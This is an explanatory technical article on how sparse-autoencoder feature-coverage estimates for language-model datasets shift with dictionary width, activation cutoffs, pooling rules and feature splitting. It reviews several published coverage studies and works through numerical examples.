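# How internal-feature coverage estimates depend on dictionary size, activation cutoffs and feature splitting

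## What is a feature-coverage estimate, and what choices does it contain?

A feature-coverage estimate gives the percentage of a language model's internal features, or concepts, that a set of texts activates, along with a list of the features that stay inactive. It can help identify behaviours that a training dataset doesn't cover. For instance, if no text in a safety dataset activates the feature for cheating in exams, a developer can write texts that do before training the model further.

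The idea comes from neural network testing, where researchers once counted neurons. In the neuron coverage measure that *DeepGauge* (2018) examines, a neuron is covered when its output exceeds a threshold set by the user, and a test set that covers more neurons is supposed to explore more of the network's states. *DeepGauge* criticises the use of one threshold for every neuron, because a neuron whose outputs are always small can never reach a value that other neurons pass easily. Neurons are also awkward units for counting concepts, since one neuron may respond to several. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Recent coverage estimates therefore count the units of a separate network, the sparse autoencoder.

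### How a sparse autoencoder encodes an activation

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer it holds one vector per token, the activation, which in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite such a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Its encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$:

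$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each coordinate of $z$ is a latent. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for latent $i$, and $z_i$ is its coefficient in the sum. Training reduces the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ while keeping most coordinates of $z$ at zero. The average number of nonzero coordinates per token is the SAE's sparsity, or L0.

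Ideally a latent stands for one concept, such as French text or requests for burglary advice, but training doesn't guarantee this. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) therefore uses "feature" for the concept and "latent" for the coordinate. A coverage estimate counts latents. Researchers choose the total number of latents, called the dictionary width, before training. Shi and colleagues point out that this number is distinct from the unknown number of features in the model. The developers of Gemma Scope, a public suite of SAEs, warned that 30 million latents would not prove that there are 30 million features.

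The function $\sigma$ determines which latents are active, and four versions of it are common. The oldest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU alone leaves too many latents active, so the trainer adds a penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$, a constant times the sum of the activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) observe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that this penalty shrinks all the activations toward zero as well as reducing their number. They prefer TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroes the rest, so the trainer sets L0 directly. With TopK, however, whether a latent is active on a token depends on the other latents. A value of 2 may be kept on one token and zeroed on another where $k$ other latents have larger values.

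BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxes this. It keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so that some tokens end up with a single active latent and others with more than eighty. After training, one global threshold replaces the batch rule; the authors estimate it by averaging the smallest positive activation over a number of batches. JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

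$$\sigma_i(u) = u \ \text{ if } u > \theta_i, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU threshold because an encoder often gives a low positive value when the concept is absent, and plain ReLU lets that value through. The trainer controls the number of active latents (L0) by setting the coefficient on a penalty that counts them.

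The activation rule affects coverage estimates because a latent is usually counted as active when $z_i > 0$. In a JumpReLU SAE, this means that the latent's pre-activation exceeded a learned threshold, while in a ReLU SAE it means only that the pre-activation exceeded zero.

### From activations to a coverage figure

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, gave the estimate its most explicit form and named it Feature Activation Coverage (FAC). They run a text $X$ through the model, take the activation of every token at one layer, and encode each with the SAE. A text of 200 tokens thus yields 200 values for every latent. Pooling reduces these to one, and their rule is the maximum:

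$$g_i(X) = \max_{t \ge t_0} z_i(t)$$

Here $t_0$ is the position after the chat template's fixed opening, so the opening does not count. Latent $i$ is present in $X$ if $g_i(X) > \delta$, where $\delta$ is the activation cutoff.

Next comes the question of which latents ought to appear. Li and colleagues first narrow the dictionary to a set $F$ of latents that bear on the task. The language model GPT-4o mini reads the ten text spans that activate a latent most strongly, summarises them, and grades their relevance as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No"; latents below "Maybe" drop out. They then take anchor data, a reference dataset that stands in for the full range of the task. Let $F(P)$ be the latents in $F$ that are present in at least one anchor text, and $F(Q)$ those present in at least one text of the dataset under examination. The two results are

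$$\text{FAC} = \frac{|F(Q)|}{|F(P)|}, \qquad F_{\text{miss}} = F(P) \setminus F(Q)$$

The second expression is the missing set: latents that the anchor data activates and the examined data does not.

The ratio's numerator can include latents that the anchor data does not activate, so a dataset can reach 100% even when its missing set is not empty. A stricter version counts only the shared latents, $|F(P) \cap F(Q)| / |F(P)|$, and always equals one minus the missing share.

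The published percentages seem to follow another rule, giving the share of initially missing latents that new synthetic texts covered. For toxicity detection, Li and colleagues found 214 latents missing from their starting data, wrote texts to cover them, and report a FAC of 81.78%, which is 175 divided by 214. In two smaller tasks with 5 and 7 missing latents, the figures are 80% and 71.43%, or 4 of 5 and 5 of 7. The share of all anchor latents covered would be different and probably higher, since the starting data already covered some of them.

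### A toy case

In this example, an SAE has five latents, all relevant to the task, and the dataset has three texts. The table shows each latent's value for each text after max pooling. The last row shows the highest value each latent reaches anywhere in the anchor data.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 4.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
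| Text C | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Anchor data, highest value | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |

Three cutoffs give three different missing sets. Coverage here is the strict version.

| Cutoff | Present in anchor data | Present in the three texts | Missing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 5 | 3 | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 5 | 2 | 1 of 2 (50%) |

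Raising the cutoff can remove latents from the missing set as well as add them, because the cutoff applies to the anchor data too. Latents 3 and 4 leave the missing set when the anchor data no longer activates them strongly enough, and latent 2 enters it when text B's weak activation of it no longer counts. As the cutoff rises from 0 to 1, coverage rises from 50% and then falls back to 50%, but the two cutoffs have no missing latents in common. At a cutoff of 1, the ratio as FAC defines it would be 100%, because it counts latent 5 in place of latent 2.

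Like the cutoff, the pooling rule can change whether a latent counts as present in a text. If latent 2 takes the values 0, 0.9 and 0 on the three tokens of text B, its maximum is 0.9 and its mean is 0.3. At a cutoff of 0.5, it is therefore present under max pooling but absent under mean pooling.

### The choices, in the order they enter

1. The model. Li and colleagues mostly read texts with the model family that they intend to train. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a single "reader" model for every text, whichever model wrote it, because their subject is the data.

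2. The layer. FAC uses layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, half-way up. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, measure the diversity of training data by its active latents in the same model, and take the final layer.

3. The dictionary width, which is 65,536 latents in the FAC study and 131,072 in Yang and colleagues' work. Public suites offer a range: *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists 16k and 262k for Gemma Scope 2. A wider dictionary may also divide one latent into several narrower ones.

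4. The sparsity: $k = 20$ in the FAC study, $k = 128$ in Yang and colleagues' main experiments. Every trainer has to settle on an L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that the choice changes what the latents stand for. In synthetic data with known features, an SAE with too low an L0 blended features that tend to occur together.

5. The training run, meaning the random starting weights and the amount and order of the data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates good reconstruction from reproducible latents and finds that the first does not guarantee the second.

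6. Pooling. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tried the last token, the mean and the maximum on one model, and only the last token cleanly separated its test conditions from their baselines. Coverage studies nonetheless have a reason to prefer the maximum: a concept that occurs once in a long text should still count.

7. The cutoff. FAC's default is 0. Yang and colleagues train with TopK and then apply a further cutoff of 10 when they use the SAE. Jiang and colleagues, when they compare how often a latent occurs in two datasets, count a document only if more than one of its tokens activates the latent. The numbers 0 and 10 do not lie on a common scale, since the size of an activation depends on how the trainer normalised the input.

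8. The number of texts, and their length. One activation anywhere is enough for presence, so adding texts to the examined dataset can only raise coverage, never lower it. Longer texts offer more chances as well; Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between a text's length and its count of active latents.

9. The anchor data. For toxicity detection Li and colleagues drew 8,637 examples from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with human preference labels, and for reward modelling 4,000. A behaviour absent from the anchor data can never appear as a gap, however important it is.

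10. The reference set, that is, the latents eligible to count at all. This is where GPT-4o mini's relevance grades enter FAC. An analyst may also exclude latents without a usable description (Jiang and colleagues had descriptions for 61,521 of 65,536), or latents that never activate or activate almost everywhere.

The number of possible coverage figures grows quickly. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of SAEs for the Qwen models, has 72 SAEs for Qwen3-8B alone, one for each of its 36 layers at each of two sparsity settings. With the three pooling rules above and the six cutoffs that Li and colleagues tried, from 0 to 4, these SAEs give 1,296 figures for one dataset and one anchor. Many of them may agree closely, but the definition gives no reason to assume that they do.

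### Level, ranking and named gaps

A coverage estimate yields three kinds of output, and whether two estimates agree depends on which one the user needs. The first is the level, as in "this dataset covers 80% of the relevant latents". The second is a ranking of several datasets by coverage, which helps someone choose one to train on. The third is a list of named gaps, which helps someone who plans to write new texts.

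The level, the named gaps and the ranking don't always change together. In the toy case, the level is 50% at two cutoffs, but the named gaps change completely. The ranking can also reverse with the cutoff. If a second dataset activates latents 1 to 4 at only 0.2 each, its coverage is 100% at a cutoff of 0 and 0% at a cutoff of 1, while the three texts cover 50% at both. A change of SAE might halve every dataset's coverage but keep their order, in which case the ranking would still be usable even though the level would be useless as an absolute measure.

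Evidence for one output is therefore not evidence for the others. Li and colleagues correlate FAC with model performance across datasets. A high correlation supports using coverage to compare those datasets under one fixed set of choices, but it doesn't show whether a dataset with 80% coverage would have the same coverage, or the same gaps, with another SAE.

The named gaps are also the hardest output to compare. An analyst can compare percentages from any two SAEs, but latent 2039 in one dictionary has no relation to latent 2039 in another. To find out whether a gap has persisted, the analyst must first match latents across the two dictionaries, and must also choose whether to match them by the similarity of their directions, the texts that activate them, or their descriptions.

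## What have published coverage studies measured?

Researchers have used coverage both to build training data and to audit benchmarks. Yang and colleagues pick a small part of an existing dataset whose texts together activate many different latents. Li and colleagues write new texts for the latents that a dataset lacks. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) looks for concepts that standard benchmarks do not test. Two related papers use latents without counting which ones are present. *Follow the Features* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) ranks latents by how strongly a dataset activates them, and *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses latents to predict which subjects a round of training will affect.

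| | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Bohacek and colleagues | Swift and Psounis | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Select training data | Write data for missing latents | Find gaps in benchmarks | Select training data | Predict effects of training |
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (main results) | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B, Gemma2-9B |
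| Layer | 31 (final) | 16 | 19 | 24 | 25 (Qwen) |
| Width | 131,072 | 65,536 | About 65,536, of which 45,199 have labels | 65,536 | — |
| Sparsity | k = 128 | k = 20 | — | "Medium" L0 | — |
| Pooling | Set of latents active in the text | Maximum | Mean over tokens | Last token | — |
| Cutoff | 10 | 0 | A tiny fraction of the benchmark's average | None | None |
| Reference set | Whole dictionary | Task-relevant latents that the anchor data activates | Whole dictionary | Four top-ranked latents and one random one | 100 latents likely to shift most in training |

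Three of the studies examine the same model, but each uses its own SAE, trained on different text and applied at a different depth. Yang and colleagues trained theirs on 10 billion tokens from RedPajama, a large open text collection. Li and colleagues used about 113 million tokens of user queries, some of them from HH-RLHF, which is also the source of their toxicity anchor data. Percentages from these studies are therefore not directly comparable.

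### Coverage as a guide to training data

Yang and colleagues work on instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns from examples of requests and good answers. Their greedy method sorts the examples by the length of the instruction, longest first, and goes down the list. It keeps an example if it activates at least one latent that no kept example has activated so far:

$$|T_{\text{kept}} \cup T_q| > |T_{\text{kept}}|$$

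Here $T_q$ is the set of latents active in example $q$, and $T_{\text{kept}}$ is the set already seen. If the list runs out before the subset is large enough, the method clears $T_{\text{kept}}$ and makes another pass over the remaining examples. A second method, meant for larger subsets, keeps an example if it shares less than 80% of the latents in $T_{\text{kept}}$.

The SAE takes activations from Llama 3.1 as input, but the model trained on the chosen examples is Llama-2-13B. That model was scored on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as using a keyword at least three times. Trained on 3,000 examples chosen greedily from a pool of 70,000, it scored 50.96 on the most lenient of four measures. Training on the full pool gave 52.04. #InsTag, which selects examples for new intention tags instead of new latents, gave 46.16. Taking the longest instructions gave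 45.08, so sorting by length doesn't account for the whole gain.

The greedy method did less well on other subsets. With 1,000 examples from the same pool, it scored 40.05, slightly behind #InsTag at 41.13. With 5,000 examples from another dataset, Alpaca, it scored 38.97, while choosing the longest instructions scored 41.97. In all of these comparisons, coverage is a rule for choosing texts, and the measured result is the trained model's accuracy. They are evidence that it is useful to look for new latents, but not that any particular coverage level is correct.

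Li and colleagues start from a list of missing latents. For each one, they give a language model the latent's description and ask for candidate texts. They score the candidates with the SAE and use the strongest and weakest as a pair of examples in a further prompt. They then keep only the new texts that activate the latent above the cutoff.

The number of missing latents varies greatly between tasks. The table also gives the correlation between FAC and performance. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the relation fits a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well the two rankings agree.

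| Task | Missing latents | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 214 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Reward modelling (scoring answers by human preference) | 312 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Steering: sycophancy | 5 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Steering: survival instinct | 7 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Instruction following | 2,004 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

These counts don't show that instruction following had the worst starting data, because each task has its own relevant latents and anchor data, and a broad task has far more eligible latents. In the steering tasks, where the aim is to push a model towards or away from a behaviour, a single latent makes up 20% or 14% of the missing set.

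After training, the toxicity-detection score (area under the precision-recall curve) rose from 38.97% for the baseline to 62.60%, compared with 58.83% for the best rival method using the same number of synthetic texts. The instruction-following win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length, rose from 1.80% to 20.27%, compared with 11.26% for the best rival. The new datasets are small, with 200 texts for toxicity, 300 for reward modelling, 2,000 for instruction following and 3 for steering.

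### How closely does FAC follow performance?

The coefficients in the table are high, and FAC correlates with the toxicity score much more strongly than ordinary measures of diversity do. Li and colleagues put its correlation at about 0.93 in this comparison, slightly below the 0.95 they give elsewhere. The share of distinct words in a dataset correlates with the score at about −0.58, and the entropy of word pairs, which is high when a dataset uses many pairs evenly, correlates at about +0.57.

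The precision of these coefficients depends on the number of datasets, which Li and colleagues don't state. Their main comparison has eight synthetic datasets, including their own, so eight points per task is a reasonable guess. With eight points, the usual 95% confidence interval around a Pearson coefficient of 0.95 runs from about 0.74 to 0.99. Around 0.72, it runs from about 0.03 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be close to zero.

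A single dataset may also account for much of the correlation. The paper's own dataset was built to activate the missing latents, so it should score high on FAC by design, and it performs best on every task. On sycophancy, it scores 40.67, while the seven rival datasets score between 5.33 and 21.33, with standard deviations of 11 to 43 across runs. If all eight points enter the correlation, one distant point at the top right can produce a high Pearson coefficient even when the other seven show little pattern. The Spearman coefficient is less sensitive to such a point because it uses only ranks. But if FAC is the share of five missing latents that a dataset activates, it can take only six values on this task, and ties are likely.

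None of this makes the relation spurious. It has the same direction on five measures, and the toxicity result would hold even with a good deal of noise. The evidence is much stronger for toxicity than for steering.

### Ten benchmarks together and one at a time

Bohacek and colleagues ask what a benchmark fails to test. Their ten benchmarks cover factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. For each benchmark item they average a latent's activation over the tokens, so that long items don't dominate. They then add up these averages across the benchmark and divide by the figure for the average latent:

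$$\chi(b,c) = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} \bar{s}_c(i)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'}\sum_{i \in b} \bar{s}_{c'}(i)}$$

In this formula, $\bar{s}_c(i)$ is the mean activation of latent $c$ on item $i$, and $K$ is the number of latents. A score of 1 means the benchmark activates the latent as much as it activates the average latent. The score is relative, so a few very active latents can raise the average and lower every other latent's score.

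For the suite as a whole, the paper averages each latent's ten scores, counting zero where the latent does not activate. It counts a latent as missing if this mean is below a cutoff printed as $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067. By this rule the suite misses 314 latents. The paper reports this as 1%, though it is 0.7% of the 45,199 latents with labels. Every benchmark except Vectara, a test of factual consistency, misses at least 30% of the dictionary on its own.

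The two results fit together because the suite misses a latent only if it is almost absent from all ten benchmarks. A latent that scores 1 on one benchmark and 0 on the other nine has a mean of 0.1, about fifteen times the cutoff, so the suite covers it. Large gaps in individual benchmarks can therefore leave only a small gap in the suite. For example, if ten benchmarks each independently missed 60% of the latents, the suite would miss only $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. Real benchmarks overlap in what they miss, so this is only an illustration.

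Averaging also means that adding texts can lower coverage, which cannot happen under FAC. A latent that scores 0.07 on one benchmark and 0 on nine others has a mean of 0.007, just above the cutoff. Adding an eleventh benchmark where it scores 0 lowers the mean to 0.0064, so the latent counts as missing even though the texts that activated it are still included.

The significance of a coverage gap depends on the benchmark's purpose. A mathematics test need not activate latents for legal language. Bohacek and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which latents are relevant to each benchmark, and it marked 34.5% as relevant to Vectara and 4.9% to WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution. They still report their main statistics on the full dictionary because filtering would introduce its own selection bias. To identify specific gaps, they used the language model again to judge which missing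 latents a benchmark ought to cover. For example, it identified that AGI Eval, a set of exam questions, lacks the latent for "thorough and objective assessment of evidence". Several of the 314 latents missing from the suite concern an assistant explaining its own limits or asking for more information.

### Strength instead of presence

A latent that fires weakly once and a latent that fires strongly in every text are equal under a presence rule. Swift and Psounis object to this in the method of Yang and colleagues, and weight latents as follows:

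$$\text{importance}_j = \frac{\mu_j \,\|w_j\|}{H(F_j \mid F_j > 0)}$$

Here, $\mu_j$ is the latent's mean activation over the dataset, and $\|w_j\|$ is the length of its decoder direction. Together they measure how much the latent contributes to the reconstruction. The denominator is the entropy of the latent's nonzero activations, so a latent with steady values ranks above one with erratic values. The researchers take the four highest-ranked latents, add one at random for variety, and select the 100 texts that express these five most strongly at the last token.

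The results are mixed. With Qwen 3 8B, the method had a win rate of 13.66% on a test based on AlpacaEval, compared with 12.00% for random texts, but two other selection methods reached 14.77% and 15.60%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method's win rate was 0.95%, higher than the other two methods' 0.55% and 0.28%. The test has 300 prompts, so a win rate of 0.95% is about three wins.

The same four latents rank highest for both UltraChat and Alpaca. One is described as "possessive 's", two concern numbers near quotation marks, and one has no description. Ranking by strength seems to favour common features of written English here, and those are the least likely to be missing from any dataset. Such a ranking may help to choose typical examples, but finding gaps requires looking at the lowest-ranked latents.

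Li and colleagues also tried weighting latents for toxicity detection. FAC was 81.78% when they counted only whether each latent was present, 79.44% when they weighted each latent by how often it occurs, and 83.65% when they weighted it by average strength. Models trained with each version scored 62.60, 61.74 and 63.01, respectively. Weighting therefore changed FAC by about two points and the models' scores by less than one.

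Zhang and colleagues measure something further from coverage, because their reference set is the latents that training is likely to change. To find these before training, they run the model on mathematics problems with and without worked examples in the prompt, and take the 100 latents whose activations differ most. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57 of these were also among the 100 that changed most after real training. They then measure how strongly questions from other subjects activate the 100 latents. After training three models on 817 mathematics examples, they found correlations above 0.7 between this score and the change in performance across the subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. This is good evidence that latents carry information about the effects of training, but the study doesn't estimate how many latents a dataset covers.

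### What the studies varied

Yang and colleagues varied the size of the subset and the model trained on it, and also tried a second SAE, a second layer and other cutoffs, reporting accuracy on IFEval after each change. Li and colleagues varied the width, sparsity and layer of their SAE and reported reconstruction error and the toxicity score. Both studies thus show whether the method still produces good training data under other settings, but not whether the same dataset would have the same coverage at a different SAE width or sparsity.

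Each study held some choices fixed. Swift and Psounis compared two pooling rules and two sizes of reading model, but acknowledge that they did not explore layer, width or L0. Zhang and colleagues used three models but only one mathematics dataset. Bohacek and colleagues kept the same pooling rule and cutoff when they repeated their analysis with SAEs for four other models. They also ran the analysis 100 times with a random 20% of each benchmark removed. The coverage scores had a standard deviation of 0.025, which is small compared with the average score of 1 but larger than the cutoff for a missing latent. This figure describes the scores in general, so it doesn't show how stable the list of 314 is.

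An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that good performance is a poor guide to whether the set of missing latents is stable. They flipped 20% of the labels that mark latents as relevant to toxicity. The original and new sets of missing latents had a Jaccard similarity of 67%, meaning that 67% of the latents in at least one set were in both. FAC fell from 81.78% to 72.90%, but the trained model's score fell only from 62.60 to 59.69 and still beat every rival.

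A correlation between coverage and performance also doesn't show how much of the relevant latents a dataset covers. Suppose one SAE gives four datasets coverage of 20, 40, 60 and 80%, and another gives them 60, 65, 70 and 75%. Each figure in the second set is the matching figure in the first divided by four, plus 55, so both sets have the same Pearson correlation with any measure of performance. But the first two datasets cover most of the relevant latents only under the second SAE.

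Even the ranking may differ. If two coverage measures correlate with performance at $r_1$ and $r_2$ on the same datasets, the correlation between the measures themselves can be as low as

$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

If coverage measures from two SAEs each correlate with performance at 0.95, as for toxicity, they must correlate with each other at 0.80 or more. If each correlates with performance at 0.72, the figure for instruction following, their correlation with each other could be as low as 0.04. Two SAEs could then predict performance equally well but rank the datasets in almost unrelated ways.

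## How do dictionary size and feature splitting change the figure?

A wider dictionary usually gives a lower coverage figure for the same data. A wider SAE tends to split a general latent into several specific ones, each of which fires on fewer texts. A small dataset then misses some of them by chance, even if it contains the general concept many times.

### Expected coverage of a random sample

Suppose that a dataset has $n$ texts drawn independently from one source, and that latent $i$ fires on a share $p_i$ of the texts in that source. One text fails to activate the latent with probability $1-p_i$, and all $n$ texts fail with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. Expected coverage is the average chance of success over the $M$ latents in the reference set:

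$$E[C_n] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

Only the texts have to be independent. The latents may fire together or apart without changing the average.

Suppose a narrow dictionary has 100 latents and the dataset has 500 texts. Ninety latents are common, each with probability $p = 0.05$ of activating on a given text, and are almost certain to activate at least once. The other ten are rarer, with $p = 0.01$, and each has a 0.7% chance of never activating ($0.99^{500}$). Expected coverage is therefore 99.9%.

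Now suppose that a wider SAE splits each of the ten rarer latents into ten specific ones, with $p = 0.001$ each. The texts are the same, but each specific latent has a 60.6% chance of staying inactive ($0.999^{500}$). Expected coverage falls to

$$\frac{90 + 100 \times 0.394}{190} = 68.1\%$$

The table compares this fall with the effect of a real gap, where one of the ten original concepts is missing from the data.

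| Data | Narrow dictionary (100 latents) | Wide dictionary (190 latents) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 texts, every concept present | 99.9% | 68.1% |
| 500 texts, one rarer concept absent | 98.9% | 66.0% |
| 5,000 texts, every concept present | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| 5,000 texts, one rarer concept absent | 99.0% | 94.4% |

With 500 texts, splitting lowers coverage by 32 points, while losing a whole concept lowers the wide dictionary's figure by only 2 points. Random sampling could obscure a change that small. If the latents fire independently, the wide dictionary's figure has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points across random samples.

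The list of named gaps has the same problem. The wide dictionary leaves about 61 latents missing on average when every concept is present, and about 65 when one concept is absent. Only ten of those 65 belong to the absent concept, and an analyst reading the list cannot identify them from their absence alone.

Ten times more data reverses the fall in coverage. If a latent splits into $m$ equally frequent parts, a dataset needs about $m$ times as many texts to cover each part as reliably as it covered the whole. Coverage can therefore be 68% because the sample is too small for the dictionary, even if the source lacks nothing. The larger dataset also makes the real gap easier to see, since removing the concept now lowers the wide dictionary's coverage by 5 points.

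### Repeated texts, uneven splits and small anchors

Real texts are rarely independent, because datasets contain near-duplicates, prompts built from one template and several turns of the same conversation. If the 500 texts are really 50 groups of ten near-copies, the right value of $n$ is closer to 50. At $n = 50$, expected coverage is 87.0% for the narrow dictionary and 46.3% for the wide one.

Deliberately varying the texts has the opposite effect. The subsets that Yang and colleagues select should have higher coverage than a random sample of the same size. The number of synthetic texts that Li and colleagues need depends on how many latents are missing, not on how rare those latents are in ordinary data.

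The example also assumes that each latent splits evenly. If one of the ten parts instead takes 91% of the original latent's cases and the other nine take 1% each, the average frequency of the parts is still 0.001. But coverage at 500 texts falls further, to 54.9%, because the common part gains little from being more common and the others become very rare. Overlap between the parts raises coverage. A long text about dogs may mention four breeds and activate four specific latents, so each part can have more than its share of the original frequency.

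In FAC, the anchor data also changes the denominator, and a smaller anchor makes the dataset look more complete. With an anchor of $N$ texts from the same source, latent $i$ enters the reference set with probability $1-(1-p_i)^N$. With 5,000 anchor texts, nearly all 190 latents enter, and the strict coverage of the 500 texts is about 68.2%. With 500 anchor texts, only about 39 of the 100 specific latents enter, and strict coverage of the same 500 texts rises to about 81.5%.

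For two random samples of equal size, the ratio that defines FAC would be about 100% at any dictionary width, because the samples activate the same number of latents on average, though not the same latents. Feature splitting would show up only in the set of missing latents.

Most anchor datasets are much larger than the datasets they are used to evaluate. A latent that fires on one text in 10,000 has a 58% chance of entering the reference set built from the 8,637 anchor texts that Li and colleagues use for toxicity, but only a 2% chance of appearing in a random sample of 200 texts.

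### From one base64 latent to many

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023 in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained SAEs of several widths on a small language model and followed the latents for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. With 512 latents, a single latent fired on base64 strings. With 4,096, one fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on strings that decode to readable text. With 16,384, there were many more base64 latents.

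A dataset whose only base64 strings are encoded images would cover the single base64 latent in the narrowest dictionary, but perhaps only two of the three in the next. The gap would matter to a developer worried about harmful requests disguised as base64, because those requests decode to readable text. For most other purposes, the narrowest dictionary's coverage estimate is good enough.

Features for common words also split. In another of their dictionaries, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A dataset of cooking texts won't activate the latent for "the" in abstract algebra, and a coverage estimate over the whole dictionary gives this gap the same weight as any other.

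At a fixed sparsity, the average latent is active on a smaller share of tokens as the dictionary widens. If L0 latents are active on each token and the dictionary has $W$ latents, that share is $\text{L0}/W$. The table applies this formula to two families of SAEs, a GPT-2 family from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) and a Llama family from Li and colleagues.

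| Model | Width | L0 | Share of tokens that activate the average latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 35.2 | 4.6% |
| GPT-2 Small | 6,144 | 43.8 | 0.71% |
| GPT-2 Small | 98,304 | 43.9 | 0.045% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16,384 | 19.75 | 0.12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65,536 | 19.41 | 0.030% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 131,072 | 19.21 | 0.015% |

The average latent in the widest GPT-2 dictionary activates about a hundredth as often as the average latent in the narrowest. General latents may have split, or they may have survived alongside many new, rare ones. Telling which happened requires comparing individual latents, not just averages.

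### New concepts, finer versions and combinations

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return some ideal set of "true features", and that narrower dictionaries represent the same content less specifically. If so, the coverage of a large enough dataset would approach a single value as dictionary width grew. Leask and colleagues tested the conjecture by inserting a latent from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measuring the reconstruction error, a method they call stitching.

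If adding a latent from the wider SAE to the narrower one lowers the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked and is called novel. If the error rises, the narrower SAE already represented that information, and the combined SAE adds it twice. Such a latent is called a reconstruction latent and is typically a finer version of something in the narrower dictionary. Testing every combination would take too long, so latents are classified by direction instead. In the GPT-2 SAEs, a latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the narrower dictionary is below 0.7.

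*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the same work by Bussmann and Leask, gives full counts for the step from 768 to 1,536 latents. It found that 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) were novel by the 0.7 rule, though the post's summary gives about 35%. Adding all 657 to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure". The most similar latent in the narrower dictionary has a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to it and concerns words such as "suggest" and "note".

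The sorting rule is rough. Of the 879 latents it classed as reconstruction latents, 281 also reduced the error when Bussmann and Leask added them one at a time. They describe the threshold as somewhat arbitrary, and the later paper uses a threshold of 0.4 for Gemma Scope.

Novel latents affect coverage differently from finer versions of existing ones. A novel latent can expose a gap that the narrower dictionary could not represent, so some of the extra gaps in a wide dictionary are real discoveries. Novel latents can also raise coverage if they are common. In the example, adding 50 new latents with $p = 0.05$ to the wide dictionary raises its coverage from 68.1% to 74.7%. Coverage therefore doesn't always fall as width increases, and the size of a fall isn't enough to tell how much of it comes from splitting.

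Some latents in the wider dictionaries resembled several latents in the narrower one, which suggests that the wider SAEs had combined concepts as well as split them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE can use six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and activate two for each object. A wide SAE can use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one. The second arrangement is sparser, so training favours it when the dictionary is large enough.

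A dataset with a blue square, a red circle and a green triangle covers all six latents in the narrow dictionary but only three of the nine in the wide one. The other six are combinations the dataset lacks, such as "red square", although it contains a red circle and a blue square.

To look for such combinations in a real SAE, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the directions of the first. It approximated each of the 49,152 latent directions as a combination of about four of its own 2,304 latents, and explained 55% of the variance. The parts of the Albert Einstein latent included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

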